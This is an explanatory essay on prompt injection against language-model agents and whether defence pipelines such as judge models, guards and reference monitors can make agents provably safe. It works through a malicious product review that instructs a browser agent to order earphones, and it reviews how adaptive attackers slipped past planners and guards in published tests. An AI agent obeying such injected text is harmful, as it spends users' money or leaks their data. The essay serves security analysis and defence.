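# Can a defence pipeline make a language-model agent provably safe against prompt injection?

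## Prompt injection, agents and the parts of a defence pipeline

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The software gives the model a text to work on, such as an email to summarise, and the model follows an instruction contained in that text. The damage is a bad answer if the model can only write, but a model that can also send mail, spend money or delete files can do so without a request from anyone authorised to make one.

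The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) shared examples that Riley Goodside had posted a day earlier. In the first, GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, was asked to translate a sentence into French and followed the instructions in the sentence instead. Developers have since built defence pipelines, which are sequences of checks on what an agent reads, plans and does. Some call their pipelines secure by design, citing a measured rate of blocked attacks or a theorem. Whether any pipeline can make an agent provably safe depends first on what its parts are and which of them have to work.

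### How an agent reads and acts

An agent is a language model placed in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here aₜ is the action at step t, f is the model and p is the user's request. Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory, a list of every earlier action and the observation it returned, and Mₜ is memory that persists between tasks. The tilde means the model samples the action, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The action changes something in the world and returns an observation. The software then appends the action and observation to the trajectory, and the loop starts again.

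Suppose a user asks a browser agent to compare wireless earphones on a shopping site and tell her which pair is the best value. Her account there has a saved card. A customer review of one pair contains some praise and an instruction to the agent to order that pair immediately. The agent's first action opens the search results. Its second opens a product page, and the resulting observation includes the review. From the third action on, the review is in the trajectory and is part of the input the model uses to choose what to do.

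Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, a defence for browser agents, illustrate their problem with almost the same page, and their figure shows what the model actually receives. Many browser agents work from an accessibility snapshot, a text outline in which each heading, paragraph or button takes one line and carries a reference number that the agent can use to click on it. The product's name and price make one line, the latest review the next, and the last digits of the saved card the one after that. The shop wrote the first, a stranger wrote most of the second, and the third is private. The snapshot records none of this. The browser does know which site the page came from, but all three lines came from the same site. (The site's operator could mark the difference in the DOM, the tree of elements by which the browser represents the page, if the operator chose to.)

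The software then joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the snapshot into one sequence and splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The model computes a likely next token from all the tokens before it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that nothing inside the model corresponds to "data" or "instructions". Developers can put markers around the page text, and training can make a model favour the user's words over the page's. Both help, but the markers are more text in the same sequence, and the trained preference is a tendency that an attacker can try to overcome.

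### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem. A website would paste whatever a visitor typed into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries, so a visitor who typed SQL could get it executed. Parameterised queries ended this where programmers used them. The programmer sends the command with gaps in it, and the database parses it and sets its structure before the visitor's text goes into the gaps. The database can then treat that text only as values.

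That works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can determine whether each character belongs to the command or to a value. English has no such rule. The same words, "Order this pair", are a command when the user types them and a figure of speech when a happy customer does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a security vendor's paper that has not been peer reviewed, adds that training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Within days of his first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

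Opinions differ on whether it is useful to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues group it with SQL injection and buffer overflows, and conclude that structural defences proved more effective than detection each time. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests to web developers that a complete fix exists. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can always persuade to misuse its access. Both give nearly the same practical advice, which is to put enforcement in ordinary code outside the model and assume that the model will sometimes be fooled.

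### The attack and the attacker

Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the victim's software is likely to retrieve it, rather than typing into the victim's session. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, as well as code-completion tools and test applications of their own. The outcomes they list include stolen data, falsified summaries and injections that spread from one user's assistant to the next.

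Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions placed in content that an agent reads change what the agent does. Siu and colleagues make a good case for a narrower definition. A cooking agent should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an injection only if it comes from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

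The second condition lets through a case that they themselves call a security violation. In their example, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use for the ingredients. They grant that paying by that card serves the shopping task, and the formula that combines their conditions accepts any unauthorised instruction whose action serves the task. A review that instructs the earphone agent to name a particular pair as the winner would be accepted for much the same reason, since the agent would still be comparing products and reporting back. The broader definition covers both cases but leaves open which influence from a page is legitimate.

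Narisetty and colleagues set out a threat model that has become fairly standard in the literature. The attacker controls the content of at least one channel that the agent reads, but not the model's weights or the code that enforces the policy. The attacker is also "adaptive", meaning that they know the whole design, including the defence, and can adjust the attack and try again. Developer instructions and what the user types are trusted, and everything else (pages, emails, files, tool results, stored memory) is not. The two kinds of harm that matter are actions the user did not authorise, such as the purchase, and disclosure of data, such as her address or order history going to a stranger.

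Researchers disagree about whether to assume that attackers know the defence. Siu and colleagues suppose that attackers typically cannot see a system's exact security policies. A guarantee should assume that they can, because a guarantee that depends on a secret policy no longer holds once the policy leaks. Test results also support this assumption. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting the attacks to the defence.

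For browsers, Zverev and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a whole website, post text or images on a reputable site as one of its users (as in the earphone review), or control a frame embedded in a reputable page, such as an advertisement. They leave out attacks that break the browser or the website itself, for which other defences exist. They also assume that once untrusted text has reached a model, the attacker can choose that model's output. Real attackers are probably weaker, but a defence that works under this assumption doesn't depend on the model resisting injection.

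### Four places to put a check

A pipeline can filter what the agent reads, judge what it plans, restrict what it does, or ask the user. Google uses all four defences for the agent in its Chrome browser, and Parker (2025) describes each in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

The filter is a classifier that runs while the main model is already planning. It examines every page the agent sees and blocks actions based on content it flags as an attack. It can help in the earphone case only if it flags the review as an attack. Parker concedes that the filter cannot flag everything that might maliciously influence the model.

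A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each proposed action according to whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so the text of the review cannot reach it directly. If the user asked to compare earphones and the agent proposes to submit an order, the critic should veto it. A proposal to put a pair in the basket is harder to judge, since that is sometimes the only way to see the delivery charge. Parker calls the critic an extra layer. Google Cloud makes a much larger claim, calling it a "secure gatekeeper" that vetoes the action instantly if an injection tries to hijack the agent. That claim holds only if the critic never errs.

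Chrome mostly restricts which sites the agent can use. The design limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version Google shipped tracks only the second list. These restrictions limit where a hijacked agent can send data, but they don't prevent the unwanted order, because the review, the card and the checkout are all on the one site the agent needs. The lists also depend on a variant of the critic, which decides whether a new site is relevant when the agent tries to move to it.

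Finally, the agent asks the user to confirm some actions. It asks before visiting any site on a fixed list of banking, medical and similar sites. Before making a purchase or sending a message, it "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the last step to the user. This is probably the check that saves the earphone buyer's money. For it to work, the system has to recognise that the next click is a purchase, and the user has to read the question before she agrees. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who approve many requests get tired of reading them, and that an attacker can target the person as well as the model.

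### Judge models, guards and the trusted base

These checks use two kinds of component, judge models and guards. A judge model is a classifier or language model whose verdict on a text, a plan or an action decides what the pipeline allows. Chrome's page classifier and its critic are both judge models. A guard is ordinary code, outside the model, that allows or blocks an action according to a policy. The policy is the rule that lists which actions may go ahead, and with which arguments. Chrome uses a guard to check that an address written by the model is a known, public one.

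A guard applies its rule the same way every time, but the rule has to be one that code can evaluate, which rules out asking whether an action serves what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues treat that question as an oracle, a function that a perfect defence would have. They note that real systems approximate the oracle with formal verification or with a language model acting as judge, and that doing so accurately remains an open problem.

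The standard for a good guard comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. For the earphone task, the list might let the agent read product pages but not use the order form. Any attempt to place an order would then fail, whatever the review contains and however the model interprets it.

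Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker could alter the check itself. It must always be invoked, or an attacker could bypass it. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, worded the last requirement more strongly: the mechanism must be capable of being proved correct. He applied the requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system. Its memory check switched off whenever the system's supervisor program ran, which broke the second requirement. Counting the supervisor as part of the check would have broken the third, because GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

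That example contains the idea of a trusted base, which is every component that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and analysable. The base is usually larger than the guard. Zverev and colleagues explicitly include the user, the browser, the software and tools around the model, the model and its provider, and the operators of the sites that the user has chosen to trust. They trust the model only for steps at which it has seen nothing untrusted, and after that they assume that the attacker controls it. Narisetty and colleagues would add the component that determines who each piece of text came from, which they found under-specified in every system they surveyed.

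A judge model becomes part of the base if a guard acts on its verdict or if the model writes the policy. Someone or something has to fit the policy to the request, because the rule against order forms would have been wrong if the user had asked the agent to buy the best pair. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a guard that checks each tool call against a set of rules, with rules written by a language model. That model had about seven billion parameters, too many for anyone to analyse exhaustively. The attack success rate, the share of tested attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, still fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. This is a measured result, and a theorem about the same guard would have to assume that the model had written the right rules.

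## What a claim of provable safety has to state

When a theorem has to assume that a model wrote the right rules, that assumption is part of the claim, and a reader needs to see it next to the conclusion. Written out in full, a security guarantee for an agent has this form:

If A holds of the trusted base, then for every request u and every input x in X, P holds of every run of the agent on u and x.

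A claim of provable safety has to state that, if the assumptions A hold, the security property P holds on every run for every input in X, the set of inputs the attacker can supply. It has to cover every run because the model samples its actions. A weaker guarantee can instead give a probability that P holds, but then it has to state what is random.

For the earphone task, X might be every text a customer can post as a review. P might be that the agent never submits an order the user did not ask for. A might be that the guard checks each click before the browser performs it and recognises every button that submits an order. This would be a strong claim, since it covers reviews that nobody has thought of yet. It would not cover attacks hidden in images (X contains only text), leaks of the user's address (P covers only orders) or any shop whose order button the guard fails to recognise.

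A guarantee can also be true but worthless if A already contains P. Suppose a guard blocks every order that a judge model does not approve, and A is the assumption that the judge never approves an order the user did not ask for. P then follows immediately, but only because A assumes it. An assumption about ordinary code is easier to accept, because someone can check the code before the attacker writes anything.

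### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on agent security use "provable safety" for four different kinds of evidence. A measured attack rate is the share of attacks that succeeded in a test. Narisetty and colleagues' result for Progent is of this kind. A statistical bound extends such a measurement to untested attacks, provided they come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

A design argument is a prose explanation of why a defence works on every input. Zverev and colleagues make one for SPIDES, arguing that the wording of untrusted text doesn't matter because the software around the model stops that text from influencing a consequential action unless the user approves the action. Readers have to check the reasoning themselves, and whether the code implements the design. With a machine-checked theorem, a program verifies each step of the proof, which removes errors of reasoning.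 But the theorem is about a mathematical model of the agent, so someone still has to show that the running software matches it.

Only a design argument or a theorem has the form given above. The kinds are easy to confuse because one paper often contains more than one of them. Zverev and colleagues claim a 0% attack success rate "by design". The rate is a test result and "by design" is an argument, and the two need to be checked separately.

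### What zero successes can show

The test behind that 0% used the same 56 attacks on each of five models. If the true success rate were r, the chance of seeing no success in 56 independent attacks would be (1 − r)⁵⁶, which falls to 5% when r is about 5.2%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only success rates above about 5%. Testing five models doesn't make the sample five times larger, because they all faced the same attacks. Getting the bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different attacks with no successes.

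The bound also applies only to attacks sampled the same way as those 56, and an adaptive attacker does not pick attacks at random. This does little to weaken the claim for SPIDES, which rests on the design. The attacks mostly test the implementation for bugs.

A defence built from judge models has no such argument behind it, so any claim of safety rests entirely on the count of successful attacks in testing. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test report published with the model), Anthropic describes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded when the model used extended thinking. No attempts succeeded with "auto mode", which adds classifiers that inspect incoming content and outgoing tool calls. By the same arithmetic, this very good result puts the share of breakable scenarios below about 2.3%, for scenarios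 and attackers like those in the test.

### How a low rate grows

An attacker who can post one review can usually post another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred for that model, which Anthropic released in 2025. The rates come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to the model's system card, Gray Swan collected attacks from a contest with thousands of participants and kept those that worked on several models. By 2026 Claude models had come so close to the maximum on ART that Anthropic replaced it with a newer benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and several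 developers. The table compares the reported rates with those that independent attempts would give.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | If attempts were independent | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
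| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The reported figures are all lower than the prediction, most likely because the cases differ in difficulty. Some break after a few attempts and others never do, so repeated attempts on the hard ones add little. The successes in the coding test for Opus 5 were clustered in the same way. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have broken at least once. The actual number was 13, which is still about a third of the scenarios despite the low average success rate.

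Assuming that attempts are independent can underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure can do better on later attempts than on the first. The coding attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, but not against Opus 5, so 13 in 40 may understate what an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 would achieve.

Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly cite the Opus 4.5 figures as results of an adaptive coding test. Anthropic reports the coding test separately, with an attack success rate of 10.0% or 17.5% after 200 attempts, depending on the model's thinking mode. Narisetty and colleagues also describe the failure probability as climbing "toward certainty", but 63.0% after 100 attempts doesn't establish that. They are still right to conclude that a defence like this reduces the number of incidents, but that the figures don't establish an upper limit.

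Newer models are getting better at resisting injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 too. Comparing developers is harder, because an attack success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts and the channel the attacks came through. When VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by mid-2026, only Anthropic showed how success grows with the number of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived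 through tools and external content.

### Which property to guarantee

Better statistics would not settle what P should be. One candidate is action integrity, meaning that the user authorised every consequential action the agent takes. A guard can enforce this by checking actions one at a time, if someone has written down what the user authorised.

Another is noninterference, the property that changing one class of inputs cannot change what a given observer sees. To apply it to injection, take the untrusted text as the input and let the observer see only orders, payments and messages. Noninterference then requires that, for any request u and any two reviews x and x′,

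O(agent(u, x)) = O(agent(u, x′))

where O is the part of the run that the observer sees. Because the model samples, the equation has to compare probabilities, or else hold the random choices fixed. The same definition covers leaks if the private data is the input that changes and the observer is a stranger.

An agent can satisfy either property while violating the other. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the best earphones under £80, and a dishonest review persuades it to buy a bad pair for £75. If the policy allows one order of earphones under £80, the purchase satisfies action integrity. It still violates noninterference, because a different review would have led to a different order. An agent that always orders the same pair, regardless of the reviews or the user's request, satisfies noninterference but violates action integrity.

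Noninterference is also harder to check, since detecting a violation requires comparing two runs and a guard has access to only one. In practice, a guard enforces a stricter rule that implies noninterference. Narisetty and colleagues describe such a rule from Biba's classical model of integrity, in which a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. Under this rule, an agent that had read the review could not place any order, even a sensible one.

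If the observer sees the agent's final answer, noninterference forbids the earphone comparison, because an honest comparison should change when the reviews do. If the observer sees only orders and payments, the agent can make the comparison, but a false review can still distort the answer and lead the user to buy the wrong pair herself.

### What a checker would have to know

Siu and colleagues start from the observation that an action is secure or insecure only in a context. A command to delete a file may be housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why. They propose four properties:

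- Task alignment: the user's objective is a permitted one, and the run so far serves it.
- Action alignment: the next action serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: data goes only to destinations that its source has permission to send it to.

Checking them takes five oracle functions.

| Oracle | What it returns | In the earphone task |
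| --- | --- | --- |
| Hₚ | The objective behind the user's request | Compare earphones and recommend a pair |
| H_Tr | Whether the run so far serves that objective | Yes, if the agent has only searched and read |
| Hₐ | Whether the next action serves it | No, if the action submits an order |
| I | The inputs that acted as instructions for the action | The review, if it caused the order |
| L | The sources of a given input | The customer who wrote the review |

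Ordinary code can partly implement L by recording where each text came from when the agent fetched it. The other four oracles are much harder to implement. Hₚ, H_Tr and Hₐ require a judgement about what a person meant. I requires knowing which words in its input the model acted on, and Siu and colleagues note that this has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Since real systems can only approximate the oracles, a theorem that used them would need A to include, for each oracle, the assumption that the software's approximation agrees with it on every input the attacker can supply.

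The flaw in their combined definition, which accepts the recipe page that picks the user's payment card, also affects what a checker needs. The definition requires the action to serve the objective. It also requires that either every instruction came from an authenticated source or the action serves the objective. The second condition allows this alternative so that an agent may follow a stranger's recipe. But any action that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the second excludes nothing. A checker that applied the definition exactly would never need to consult I, although Siu and colleagues maintain that all four properties are necessary.

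Removing the "or" would block the card, but it would also block the oven temperature. A better definition would probably have to specify who or what may set each argument of each action. For example, it could let the recipe set the temperature but let only the user choose the card. Such a specification is a policy in the ordinary sense, which someone would have to write.

### What MELON proves

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has "provable" in its title. At each step, MELON runs the agent's model twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral prompt. The neutral prompt, used in what is called the masked run, asks for a summary of the retrieved content and tells the model to follow any instructions in it. If both runs propose a similar tool call, the call probably came from the content, and MELON stops the agent. In the earphone case, an order that appears in both runs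 almost certainly did not come from the user.

The proof concerns an extended version with n different masking prompts. This version averages the n similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ_V be the expected score when an attack has taken over the agent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then gives

probability of a missed attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

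provided that μ_V is greater than θ. A matching formula covers false alarms. With μ_V = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. (Zhu and colleagues print 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

The mathematics is fine, but the condition μ_V > θ assumes that the detectors are right on average, either over a population of attacks or for one particular attack. If the average is over a population, the scores are not independent, because all n masked runs read the same page. Suppose 70% of attacks score 1 in every masked run and 30% score 0 in every run. Then μ_V is 0.7, as in the example, and the detector misses 30% of attacks however many prompts it uses. If the average is for one particular attack, independence is more plausible, but the condition has to hold for every attack that anyone could write. An adaptive attacker would look for one that violates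 it, and the paper gives no argument that no such attack exists.

The theorem shows that combining many detectors helps if each is right on average and their errors are independent. This bound is statistical, so it is not a security guarantee, which must hold for every input.

The experiments test a different setup, in which MELON uses a single masking prompt against four fixed styles of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. On GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 16.06% to 0.24%, which is a strong empirical result. One masked run doubles the number of model calls, so the hundred masked runs in the worked example would multiply it by about a hundred.

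Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In about 73% of them, the attacker succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so extra masking prompts would not have caught these attacks.

### Why utility needs its own statement

A guard that blocks every action satisfies action integrity, noninterference and data isolation. A filter tested by Zhu and colleagues came close to this. It let a language model choose the tools a task needed and blocked all the others. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the agent's model, no attack succeeded, so the filter would rank above MELON on security alone. But the agent completed only 4.12% of ordinary tasks, against 57.73% without the filter, because the filter had removed nearly all the tools.

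A claim of safety must therefore state at least the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes, and preferably also the share it completes under attack. Under the strongest of the four attacks on GPT-4o, MELON cut attack success from 51.03% to 0.95%. The share of user tasks completed safely also fell, from 54.05% to 32.91%, because MELON ends the whole run when it detects an injection. Ending the run would satisfy an attacker who only wants the agent to fail, and most security properties permit it.

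The choice of benchmark tasks can hide how much a defence interferes with legitimate work. Zverev and colleagues point out that a defence that blocks all data movement between sites appears harmless if none of the benchmark's legitimate tasks require such movement. A claim should also count requests for approval, because a system that asks the user about everything has passed the work back to her.

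A proof can show that the guard never blocks an action the policy allows, which is a small part of utility. Developers can measure, but not prove, whether the model then completes the task.

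## A three-layer browser defence, examined layer by layer

In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) describe a three-layer browser defence they built at eBay. A scanner in the browser looks for hidden text, a language model in the cloud looks for manipulation and plans the task, and a guard in the browser checks the requests in the plan. They report that 0.88% of attacks in their test got past all three layers. They also argue that the system's security "does not depend on the correctness of a single probabilistic component". If that were true, it would be a reason to expect the defence to hold against attacks outside the test.

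### What the three layers do

The scanner, which Lan and Kaul call the Edge Sentinel, is part of a browser extension. It compares the text in the DOM with what the browser displays. If it finds text that is almost transparent, almost zero-sized or outside the visible area, it stops the request before anything leaves the computer. It makes exceptions for screen-reader labels and content further down the page. It also uses Gemini Nano, a small language model built into Chrome, to judge whether the remaining text is malicious, so even this layer contains a judge model.

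The Deep Planner receives the text that the scanner lets through. In the prototype, it is the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Its instructions are to act as a security analyst, look for patterns such as role-play or false urgency, and then write a plan for the task. The same model therefore reads the page, judges it and decides what to do next.

The Origin Guard is ordinary code. It permits a request r from the plan if

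site(r) ∈ W and verb(r) ∈ V(s)

Here W is a list of sites allowed for the task. A web request's verb gives its type. GET fetches a page, POST submits data and DELETE removes something. The scope s is either read-only or read-write, and V(s) is the set of verbs it allows. With a read-only scope, the guard blocks POST and DELETE even on a listed site. This rule is sensible for the earphone comparison because it would stop the agent from submitting an order to any shop that takes orders by POST.

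Lan and Kaul give each layer an invariant, meaning a property that is supposed to hold at every step.

| Layer | Invariant | How the layer enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge Sentinel | The agent does not reason over text that the user cannot see | Style rules and a small model |
| Deep Planner | Page content does not change the agent's objective | A language model's judgement |
| Origin Guard | No action with side effects happens unless an explicit policy, consistent with the user's intent, permits it | Ordinary code |

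The first invariant is irrelevant to the malicious earphone review, which any customer can see. Lan and Kaul say that the planner enforces the second only probabilistically, so it is a goal rather than an invariant. Only the third is left to support the claim about the design.

Their trusted base is the browser, the extension's code and the operating system. They call the language model "semi-trusted", meaning that they assume its provider is honest but that text on a page can sway the model.

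### What the tests measured

Of the 1,000 samples that the abstract calls adversarial, 322 were ordinary tasks. The other 678 were made up of 240 that used hidden text, 250 attempts to talk the model out of its instructions and 188 requests for a harmful action. Lan and Kaul generated the samples to exercise each layer, and they do not claim that the mix resembles real attacks. The counts below follow from the numbers they give for each layer.

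| Layers in use | Attacks not stopped | Share of 678 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 678 | 100% |
| Scanner | 589 | 86.9% |
| Scanner and planner | 266 | 39.2% |
| Scanner, planner and guard | 6 | 0.88% |

The guard stopped 259 attacks, which should leave seven, but Lan and Kaul report six. The attack missing from their figures makes little difference to the result.

The 100% in the first row is an assumption. Lan and Kaul count every attack on the "no filtering" configuration as a success, but real agents ignore some injections without any help. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, tested undefended browser agents on WASP, a benchmark whose attacks they consider weak. The attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against four other models. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, got a small model to leak data in 88.1% of 480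 runs, under conditions chosen to favour the attacker. Assuming that the agent obeys every injection is a reasonable way to test a defence, but the fall from 100% to 0.88% then shows how much the pipeline filters, not how much safer it makes any particular agent.

The scanner did poorly at catching hidden text, which is its job. According to Lan and Kaul, the 89 attacks it stopped were all among the 240 that used hidden text, so it caught 37% of that group. The scanner's published blocking rule omits at least one hiding technique used in the test, which may explain some of the misses. The scanner missed 86.9% of all attacks, including 151 that used hidden text, but the abstract gives this figure as the share of *semantic* attacks missed, which obscures the weak result on hidden text.

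Lan and Kaul also say that the scanner reduces calls to the cloud by 13.1%, but that figure counts only attacks (89 out of 678). Across all 1,000 samples the reduction is 8.9%, and a person whose agent rarely meets an attack would see almost no reduction.

The speed claim has a similar problem. The paper reports 0.06 milliseconds for the scanner and about 288 for the planner, and calls this a 17,000-fold difference, but the ratio is about 4,800. Using the abstract's figure of 0.02 milliseconds for the scanner, it would be about 14,400. Even 0.06 milliseconds looks too fast for a model of Gemini Nano's size to read anything, so the timing probably covers only the style rules. None of this affects security, but it is a reason to read the other figures with some care.

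The guard has the best result of the three layers. Leaving out the missing attack, 265 attacks reached it and it stopped 259. In the six failures, Lan and Kaul say, the list of permitted actions allowed the harmful step although the task did not call for it. The guard's code did what it was supposed to do, and the policy was wrong. The full pipeline also blocked only 1.7% of ordinary tasks, a small price if the figure is right. (It cannot be exact for 322 tasks, since five would be 1.6% and six would be 1.9%.)

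### The attacker who knows the design

Lan and Kaul then tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, using 300 attacks in three groups of 100. One group was designed to get text past the scanner, one worded harmful instructions as ordinary business requests, and one tried to send data to a site on the guard's list. The scanner stopped none of the 300.

| Group | Stopped by planner | Stopped by guard | Succeeded |
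| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evading the scanner | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Business wording | 39 | 59 | 2 |
| Sending data to a listed site | 91 | 9 | 0 |

Two successes in 300 is a low rate, but these are small counts, and the exact binomial method gives wide 95% confidence intervals for most of them.

| Result | Count | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test, whole pipeline | 6 of 678 | 0.3%–1.9% |
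| Main test, attacks that reached the guard | 6 of 265 | 0.8%–4.9% |
| Informed attacker, whole pipeline | 2 of 300 | 0.1%–2.4% |
| Business wording, whole pipeline | 2 of 100 | 0.2%–7.0% |
| Business wording, attacks that reached the guard | 2 of 61 | 0.4%–11.3% |
| Either of the other two groups | 0 of 100 | 0%–3.6% |

So neither test establishes a success rate below 1%, even for attacks like those it used. The informed attacker's overall success rate also depends on the mix of attacks, and a real attacker who learned that business wording works would have no reason to spend two thirds of the attempts on something else. Lan and Kaul also don't describe any attempt to revise a failed attack, which an adaptive attacker would do.

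They say the guard stopped the leaks to listed sites because a request carrying data does not fit a read-only task. But the planner had already stopped 91 of the 100, so the guard faced only nine. Stopping all nine is compatible with a failure rate as high as 34%. The rule they cite is also missing from their description of the guard, which checks the site and the verb. Ordinary GET requests routinely carry data. A search for "wireless earphones" sends those words to the shop, and a guard that blocked every such request would stop the comparison at its first step. The guard must have some way to tell acceptable data from the rest, but the paper doesn't describe it.

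Meng and colleagues avoided the first of these problems when they tested their own guard. They replaced the agent with scripts that carried out twelve of WASP's attacks directly, so no model could refuse. The guard blocked all twelve. They chose attacks whose actions the policy forbade, so the test checks whether the guard enforces its policy, but not whether actions the policy allows could cause harm.

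### Who sets the scope

How the two successful attacks worked matters more than their number. According to Lan and Kaul, the attacks caused the system to authorise a read-write mode, and the guard then let the harmful action through.

This should have been impossible if the scope depended only on the user. In describing the implementation, Lan and Kaul say that the system classifies "the user's initial goal" as read-only or read-write. A classifier that saw only the user's request could make mistakes, but text on a page could not cause them. Their limitations section gives a different account: "deterministic enforcement depends on the intent scope selected by the planner", and a persuasive enough text can move a task into the permissive mode. The planner reads the page. Writing u for the user's request, x for the page text and g for the planner's choice of scope, the guard's rule is really

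site(r) ∈ W and verb(r) ∈ V(g(u, x))

The guard is still deterministic in the sense that the same request and scope always give the same answer. But the attacker writes x, and x helps determine which rule the guard applies.

Suppose the earphone review leads the planner to infer that the user wants to buy a pair, and the planner sets the scope to read-write. The order goes to a listed site and uses a verb that the scope now allows, so the guard approves it even though the guard's code has no bug.

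It follows that the planner belongs in the trusted base. "Semi-trusted" is a fair description of a language model, but a guarantee either needs a component to be right or it doesn't. The third invariant requires a policy consistent with the user's intent, and for that the planner has to choose the right scope on every page an attacker could write. (How a guarantee changes when it assumes something like this about a judge model is a general question, and it arises in many other defences.)

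The claim that security does not depend on a single probabilistic component is false for this design, a point more or less conceded in the limitations section. The planner both recognises attacks and sets the scope after reading the same text, so an attacker needs only one text that makes it fail at both. Two of the hundred attacks did this. The two layers do catch different failures most of the time. Of the 61 business-worded attacks that the planner missed, the guard stopped 59, presumably because the planner had still set the right scope.

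Other browser defences keep page text away from this decision. Parker explains that the model that approves new sites for Chrome's agent receives no untrusted web content, and that it also checks any navigation to a new site that a page starts by itself. In ceLLMate, a model selects permissions from a prewritten list, using only the user's request and the permissions' descriptions. The user confirms the selection, which stays fixed until she changes it.

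The models that Meng and colleagues tested for this job picked exactly the right permissions in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of website. Some of the errors gave the agent more access than it needed. The guarantee therefore still depends on a language model, but that model now has to be right about requests that users write, which the attacker does not control. In exchange, the user loses some flexibility, because ceLLMate grants no permissions if the request does not say which website to use.

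### Requests that the guard allows

Even with the right scope, an HTTP verb is a crude measure of what an action does. If the user asks the agent to buy the best pair, the scope has to be read-write, and the guard then allows any POST to the shop, including one that orders the wrong pair, places a second order, or changes the delivery address.

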